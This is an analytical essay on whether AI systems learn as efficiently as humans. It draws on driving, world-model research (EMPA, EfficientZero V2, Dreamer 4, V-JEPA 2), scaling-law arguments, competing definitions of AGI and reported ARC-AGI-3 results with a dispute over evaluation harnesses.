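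The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games, showing every object as a plain colored block. They measured how many levels each player completed and how many actions the player needed. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep-learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

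In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as a typical person. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and hadn't finished the rest after a million.

But EMPA's task was made much easier in two ways. The program received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret an image. The games were also written in the same language as its candidate rules, so the right rules were nearly always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the program's assumptions less closely. Nobody has a comparable language for roads, in which a few lines could describe a cyclist's hesitation or a child about to run after a ball.

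EMPA failed badly on many games when it explored with random actions instead of deliberately, even though it kept its assumptions about objects. Removing parts of its planning also caused failures. So people may learn quickly partly because of what they know and partly because of how they use it to decide what to try next.

### How planning in a world model saves practice

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns quickly without any earlier experience. It learned each of 26 Atari games from scratch, using the equivalent of two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

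EfficientZero V2 learns a world model as it plays. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers called a state. A second predicts the next state and the reward that would follow from an action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward is still to come. Before it acts, the program uses these networks to imagine several courses of action. It scores an imagined future of *H* steps roughly as follows:

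$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat{r}_t + \gamma^H \hat{V}(\hat{s}_H)$$

The predicted rewards are r̂, and V̂ is the estimated future reward from the last imagined state, ŝ. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a driver is approaching a stopped truck and γ is 0.9 (all the numbers here are invented). If she keeps her speed, the model predicts rewards of 1 and 1, then −10 for a crash that ends the trip, for a score of 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. If she slows down, it predicts 0.5 at each of three steps and a value of 5 for everything after that, for a score of 5.0. She can choose to slow down without ever having hit a truck, as long as the model predicts the crash correctly.

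The program also uses the plans to train its network to suggest the better action directly next time. It re-examines old experiences with its latest model, so it can learn from the same minute of play repeatedly.

Planning with an inaccurate model can make performance worse. Wang and colleagues show that errors in the predicted states and rewards carry over into the scores, so they rely on rewards from actual play early in training. They also suggest that fifteen steps, the distance a rival program predicts ahead, may be too far because small errors accumulate.

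EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games but fell far short on some of the others. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100, while the human player scored almost 70,000. It scored zero in Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. A person who sees a chicken beside a road can guess the goal, but a planner can't work toward a reward that it has never encountered and has no basis for predicting.

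World models alone haven't closed the gap in driving either. Knoche points out that Waymo and Tesla already train their driving programs inside learned simulators but still use enormous amounts of data.

### Watching first and practicing later

Minecraft, a game in which players explore a large world and dig for materials, is a harder test than Atari. Finding a diamond takes a long series of tasks, such as making increasingly good tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The paper describes a program that learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps of play.

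Its successor, Dreamer 4, found diamonds without practicing in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then had a policy practice inside it. The policy did much better than an earlier OpenAI program that had learned from 100 times as much data.

The model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when the researchers supplied the players' keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. This matters for LeCun's proposal because ordinary video doesn't come with a record of anyone's muscle movements. A program could learn from plain video how things move, then learn from a little of its own experience how its actions change what happens.

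*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this on real robots. The model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories that were not in those recordings, arms using the model picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, with no training on the task itself. The researchers gave each robot a picture of the goal, and the model chose movements by predicting which would produce that scene.

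V-JEPA 2 follows a design that LeCun has promoted for years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says a model should predict a compressed description of a video that keeps only what matters for the next action. He says it shouldn't try to predict every detail, because nobody could guess the texture of a carpet before the camera reaches it.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to Byrnes's challenge. Sixty-two hours is about as much practice as a British learner gets before passing the driving test. But the robots only had to pick up and place objects, which a toddler can do, and a million hours of video is about eleven times the teenager's whole waking life.

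Two papers from 2026 try to make such models easier to use. The planner in *Grounded World Model* can take a goal in words instead of a picture, because it converts the instruction and the imagined results into the same numerical form and compares them. *One from Infinity* notes that planning also takes computing time before each action, so it looks for ways to turn a trained world model into a policy with little computation.

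*HOST* (2026) reports that robots learned new skills, each from one video of a person doing it. They learned each skill about 507 times faster than by fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations, and succeeded more often. A ten-year-old might similarly learn to load a dishwasher by watching a parent once. The speedup counts only the time spent on the new skill, so it should be compared with the minute she spends watching, not with her ten years of life.

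### What blindness shows about sensory data

If earlier experience helps people learn quickly, the amount of sensory data they receive may matter. LeCun estimates in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old would have received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes over 16,000 waking hours, roughly 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time of the interview.

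Knoche thinks this estimate is too high. Measurements of guinea pigs' eyes suggest that each nerve fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not the 10 bytes LeCun assumed, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same things. These corrections cut the rate by a factor of about 13. Even so, a twelve-year-old has taken in about 15 times as much information through sight as there is in the largest text collections used to train open models in 2026.

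Byrnes and Patel both object that people who are blind from birth are generally as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he says he hasn't checked this and calls the calculation controversial. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

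This is a good argument against explaining intelligence by the number of bytes, but a weaker one against explaining it by experience. A blind child misses most of the data a sighted child receives, but has nearly as many hours of experience. She still handles cups, bumps into furniture and hears cars approach. This can teach her that objects are solid and that fast-moving ones are dangerous, which is the kind of thing a learner driver already knows before the first lesson. Hours are therefore probably a better rough measure of earlier experience than bytes.

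The argument is also weak evidence about driving, which depends heavily on sight. A fairer test would be a task that blind and sighted people can both learn, such as assembling an unfamiliar object by touch. If blind people learned it just as fast, their smaller amount of sensory data would not be slowing their learning.

The quality of experience may matter more than the quantity. Children can explore and ask questions, while a model trained on recordings gets only what somebody else recorded. Gwern notes that this active learning could in theory explain the entire gap, but doubts it does, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

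### Whether a bigger model would need less data

Knoche also argues that the brain learns from less data because it is so large. It has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times as large as any model that fits in that memory. Knoche admits that this equivalence is very uncertain.

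Patel replies that size can't make up the difference. His evidence is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022, often called the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the model's error at predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Because *N* and *D* appear in separate terms, a bigger model reduces only the error due to its limited size.

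Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computing power between size and data in the best way. The size term is then β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same total error with less data, by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this is about 8.5, which supports Patel's estimate of about 10. A later correction to the constants lowers it to about 7. Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times, so he concludes that human learning follows a different curve.

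Patel's calculation is right for a model with the best balance of size and data, but a car's model may be far from that balance. Suppose a model of fixed size trains on 1,000 times the best amount of data for that size. Almost all of its avoidable error then comes from being too small. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/900 of the data. Patel's limit of 10 therefore doesn't rule out Knoche's explanation for cars.

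But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to text, so Knoche would need evidence that it applies to driving at all. It also describes a model learning one body of data from scratch, while the teenager is adding a skill to a large brain that is already trained.

The idea can be tested even with a model too big for a car's small computer. A company could train a very large model in a data center on varied video and virtual worlds, give it only thirty hours of driving data, and test it in a realistic simulator. If it drove as well as a newly licensed teenager, Byrnes would be wrong.

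## From physical tasks to general intelligence

In his July 2026 post, LeCun replied to Andrew Gordon Wilson's claim that AI now beats most people at most problems they could solve on paper. LeCun didn't dispute this, but he listed the examples of the car, the ten-year-old and the house cat, and ended with "The G in AGI is nonsense."

Both men could be right about the facts, since Wilson was describing written problems and LeCun was describing cars and robots. What is less clear is whether a machine's trouble with cars and dishes is evidence about its intelligence in general. To get from those failures to the conclusion that human-level AI is far off takes four steps:

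1. No machine learns to drive in twenty hours, or does a new chore when first asked.
2. Human learning must therefore have something that machines lack.
3. General intelligence requires that missing ingredient.
4. Human-level AI is therefore far off.

The claim about driving and chores has held up so far, but each later step in the argument can fail even if the earlier ones are true. If Knoche is right that machines learn slowly because they start with too little experience, their learning methods may not lack anything important. People could also have a special way of learning that helps with driving but isn't necessary for general intelligence. Even if it is necessary, somebody might work out next year how to build it.

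LeCun believes that machines lack something. "We're missing something big," he said in India in February, according to *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026). He is more careful about saying how long it will take to find.

### Definitions with and without a body

Whether general intelligence requires physical skill depends partly on how the term is defined. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), sort definitions by which tasks count and by whether a system must already do them or only be able to learn them.

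Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a physical test in 2010: a machine should be able to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. The machine has to succeed on its first attempt in a new place, but a company could train it in thousands of other kitchens beforehand. The forecasting site Metaculus also includes a physical task in its question about the first general AI system, which must, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions. An AI that did better research than every living scientist would still fail both tests until someone connected it to good enough robotic hands.

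Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2024) are based on how well and how widely a system performs, but leave out physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. By either standard, a machine could be an AGI without being able to drive a car. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also defines AGI by "cognitive" tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because driving also requires cognitive skills, such as guessing that a child is about to run into the road.

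OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This description doesn't mention bodies, but economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as cleaning, nursing and building. Whether OpenAI's AGI would need robots depends on whether the work that can be done without them counts as "most" of the total.

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were. This is close to LeCun's view, but stricter about how to compare learners. By Chollet's definition, the teenager's twenty hours in the car can't be counted alone, because she also brings sixteen years of experience.

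Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to Chollet's. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks people can't, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. They refuse to call this "general" because they think human intelligence is specialized too. As evidence of that specialization, LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. The Decoder reports that Hassabis replied to an earlier version of the chess argument by saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

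LeCun's position makes the dishwasher an awkward test of general intelligence. If people are specialists, loading a dishwasher is one of their specialties, and a machine that can't do it lacks a human skill rather than generality. Goldfeder and colleagues even write that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". LeCun's complaint then holds only for learning methods. A good method should produce a laundry folder about as quickly as a person learns to fold, even if the resulting machine is no use for proteins.

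So the third step is true by definition for Wozniak and Metaculus, and false by definition for Morris and colleagues. For Chollet and LeCun, it depends on whether machines can learn new things quickly, which researchers can test without a robot.

### Learning new games without a body

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation built such a test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It is a collection of small, original video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or what the keys do. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so players can't guess, as Dubey and colleagues' players could, that a pictured key opens a door. Nothing changes until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes.

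The score depends on the number of moves, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level a model completes, it earns

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is the number made by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that takes twice as many moves as that person gets 25%.

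When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The record then rose quickly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reported | Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
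| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

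Chollet accepted part of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says it is fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not software made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It still prefers the standard one for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

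The harness that preserves memory seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The choice of harness also affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. With memory preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

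With its memory preserved, Astra also needed less practice than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as the human baseline. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores above 97% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though they may have used the more generous harness. Many smaller models still scored below 6%, including Inkling 2 Small, which had scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles.

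This is a problem for the claim that human learning has something machines lack. LeCun counts only the teenager's hours in the car and treats her earlier life as background. If we treat Astra's training the same way and count only its moves in a new game, it learns faster than most people.

LeCun could reply that background knowledge explains these results. ARC Prize keeps its official games private, but a company can still train a model on huge numbers of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' numbering of colors in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the predecessor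 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

Anyone who defends LeCun with this reply also has to apply it to people and count the teenager's childhood experience, as Chollet's definition does.

The games also leave out what makes driving hard. Each cell is one of sixteen colors, the rules never vary and the player can think without a time limit before moving. LeCun attributes slow progress in robotics to the continuous, noisy signals of the physical world. Astra's success is compatible with that explanation but harder to reconcile with his doubts about whether language models can predict and plan. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow. When it could also run code, it wrote a simulation of each game and checked its predictions against what happened. Those are world models,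 though of very simple worlds. They suggest that any ability still missing is specific to noisy, fast-moving surroundings. A defender of the third step would then have to show that general intelligence requires quick learning in those surroundings in particular.

### What paralysis shows about needing a body

Stephen Hawking worked as a physicist for decades after motor neuron disease had taken away almost all his movement. He couldn't have made coffee in Wozniak's random kitchen, but nobody would conclude that he lacked general intelligence. A person can lose physical abilities and remain intelligent, so a machine's failure at physical tasks can't by itself show that it isn't intelligent.

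But Hawking had an ordinary childhood, and his illness began when he was about 21. People who have never walked are better evidence about whether a mind needs a body to develop. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from infancy, never walk without treatment but usually have normal intelligence. Their minds still develop with a body, though, since most can use their hands to some extent and they feel it when a parent lifts them.

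LeCun told Manyika that eight-month-olds in highchairs repeatedly throw their toys on the ground to see them fall, and that by ten months they have understood gravity. If a baby who is too weak to throw toys but can watch her brother do it still learns about gravity, that is encouraging for LeCun's plan to teach machines mostly from video. It wouldn't show whether someone who had never moved, or felt anything move, would learn as much.

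The example of paralyzed people also doesn't answer LeCun's main complaint, that machines don't *understand* the physical world. A paralyzed woman can sit in a stranger's kitchen and tell a helper how to load the dishwasher, noticing when a bowl is about to tip over or a big pan is blocking the spray. As a passenger, she can shout when a cyclist wobbles. She can't load the dishwasher or drive the car herself, but she has the understanding that LeCun doubts machines have.

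Researchers could give an AI model the same job. The model would watch an unfamiliar kitchen through a camera and instruct a person, who would do only what it said. If the person loaded the dishwasher properly, robots' failures at the chore would be evidence of clumsiness rather than of AI's poor understanding of kitchens. Robot clumsiness couldn't explain any broken plates. The program that coached π0.7 in using the air fryer did something similar, but it had trained on a human coach's instructions. Driving would be harder to test this way because spoken advice often comes too late.

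### Training once and copying the result

AI has become very good with language despite learning it slowly. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. These models learn language far less efficiently than any child, yet they are the same ones Wilson's claim about problems on paper refers to.

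Patel explains why companies can afford this. Someone who had to read every public program on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to become a competent developer would never be worth training, because she would be old before she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If training cost a billion dollars and the model had ten billion sessions (both figures are invented), the training cost would be ten cents per session.

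The same arithmetic applies to cars. Waymo's cars had driven on roads for roughly 330,000 hours by October 2018, compared with a teenager's twenty. But British learners need 50 to 72 hours each, so between 4,600 and 6,600 of them also put in 330,000 hours in total. Each new learner has to start from the beginning, whereas Waymo can copy its software into another car for almost nothing. Waymo has done much more training since 2018, so its present cars rely on more than 330,000 hours, but the training time per car still falls with each car it adds.

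Copying helps only if the copies meet situations like those in the training. Patel thinks some jobs consist largely of common tasks, which a company can prepare a model for in advance, while others bring problems every day that are unlike anything the model has seen. He puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than now. LeCun similarly says that companies can train language models for common questions, but there are always many rarer ones on which a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

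Copies of the same software also share its mistakes. When Waymo's software misread closed freeway lanes, thousands of cars had the same fault. A human driver who makes that mistake can learn from it the same evening, and most other drivers never had the problem. Waymo can in principle correct all its cars with one update, but its engineers have to find a fix first.

A machine that learns slowly could still do a large share of the world's paid work. That might meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it wouldn't meet Chollet's. Anyone who argues that general intelligence requires fast learning should therefore say whether they mean intelligence as a scientist would define it or the ability to replace workers, because replacing workers may require much less fast learning.

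### Missing ideas and missing years

LeCun plainly uses "far from human-level intelligence" to mean that today's machines are the wrong kind of thing, not that the right kind is many years away. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will some day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he thinks this needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and that making current systems bigger won't be enough.

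Nobody can predict a date from that. LeCun gives examples of both fast and slow progress. He says basically every phone used deep learning for speech recognition within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it helped. But he also says that turning a published idea into an industry can take five to thirty years, and that it did for deep learning.

Experts can badly misjudge how fast AI will improve, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that people would continue to need fewer moves than AI, even on games that AI could solve. Less than six months later, Astra was using about half as many moves as the median player. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, and says its games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Self-driving, by contrast, has progressed more slowly than expected, and there is still no level-5 car seventeen years after Google started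 its project.

According to Patel, AI companies also plan to automate AI research with models that learn as inefficiently as today's, and then have those models discover how to learn efficiently. He leaves open whether this can work. If it can, machines might be only a few years from human-level learning, even though they now learn very differently from people. The plan fails if the research itself requires the quick learning that models lack.

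Slow progress in driving and household chores has so far been a poor predictor of AI's progress in other areas, such as law and mathematics. When Meta published LeCun's driving comparison in February 2022, no AI program had passed the bar exam or won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By February 2026, LeCun was listing bar exams and math olympiads among AI's successes, while still using the example of the teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours.

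Forecasts in the opposite direction have been no better. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. This took about three decades, and it gave little indication of when machines would drive or write.

Recently, advances in language and image models have helped robotics more than the reverse. The robot model π0.5, for example, handled unfamiliar kinds of objects better because its training included web data. Better language and image models may therefore be a reason to expect better robots, but the state of robotics has been a weak guide to what language models will do next.

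Physical tasks might help predict something narrower than general intelligence, such as when AI could do certain desk jobs. Driving is hard partly because rare situations matter and a single mistake can kill, and some desk jobs have similar features. For a hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions, being right 99% of the time isn't good enough. If Karpathy's "march of nines" applies to her work too, the time it took to get from the first good self-driving demonstrations to driverless taxis may be a better guide to how soon AI could do her job than scores on written exams.
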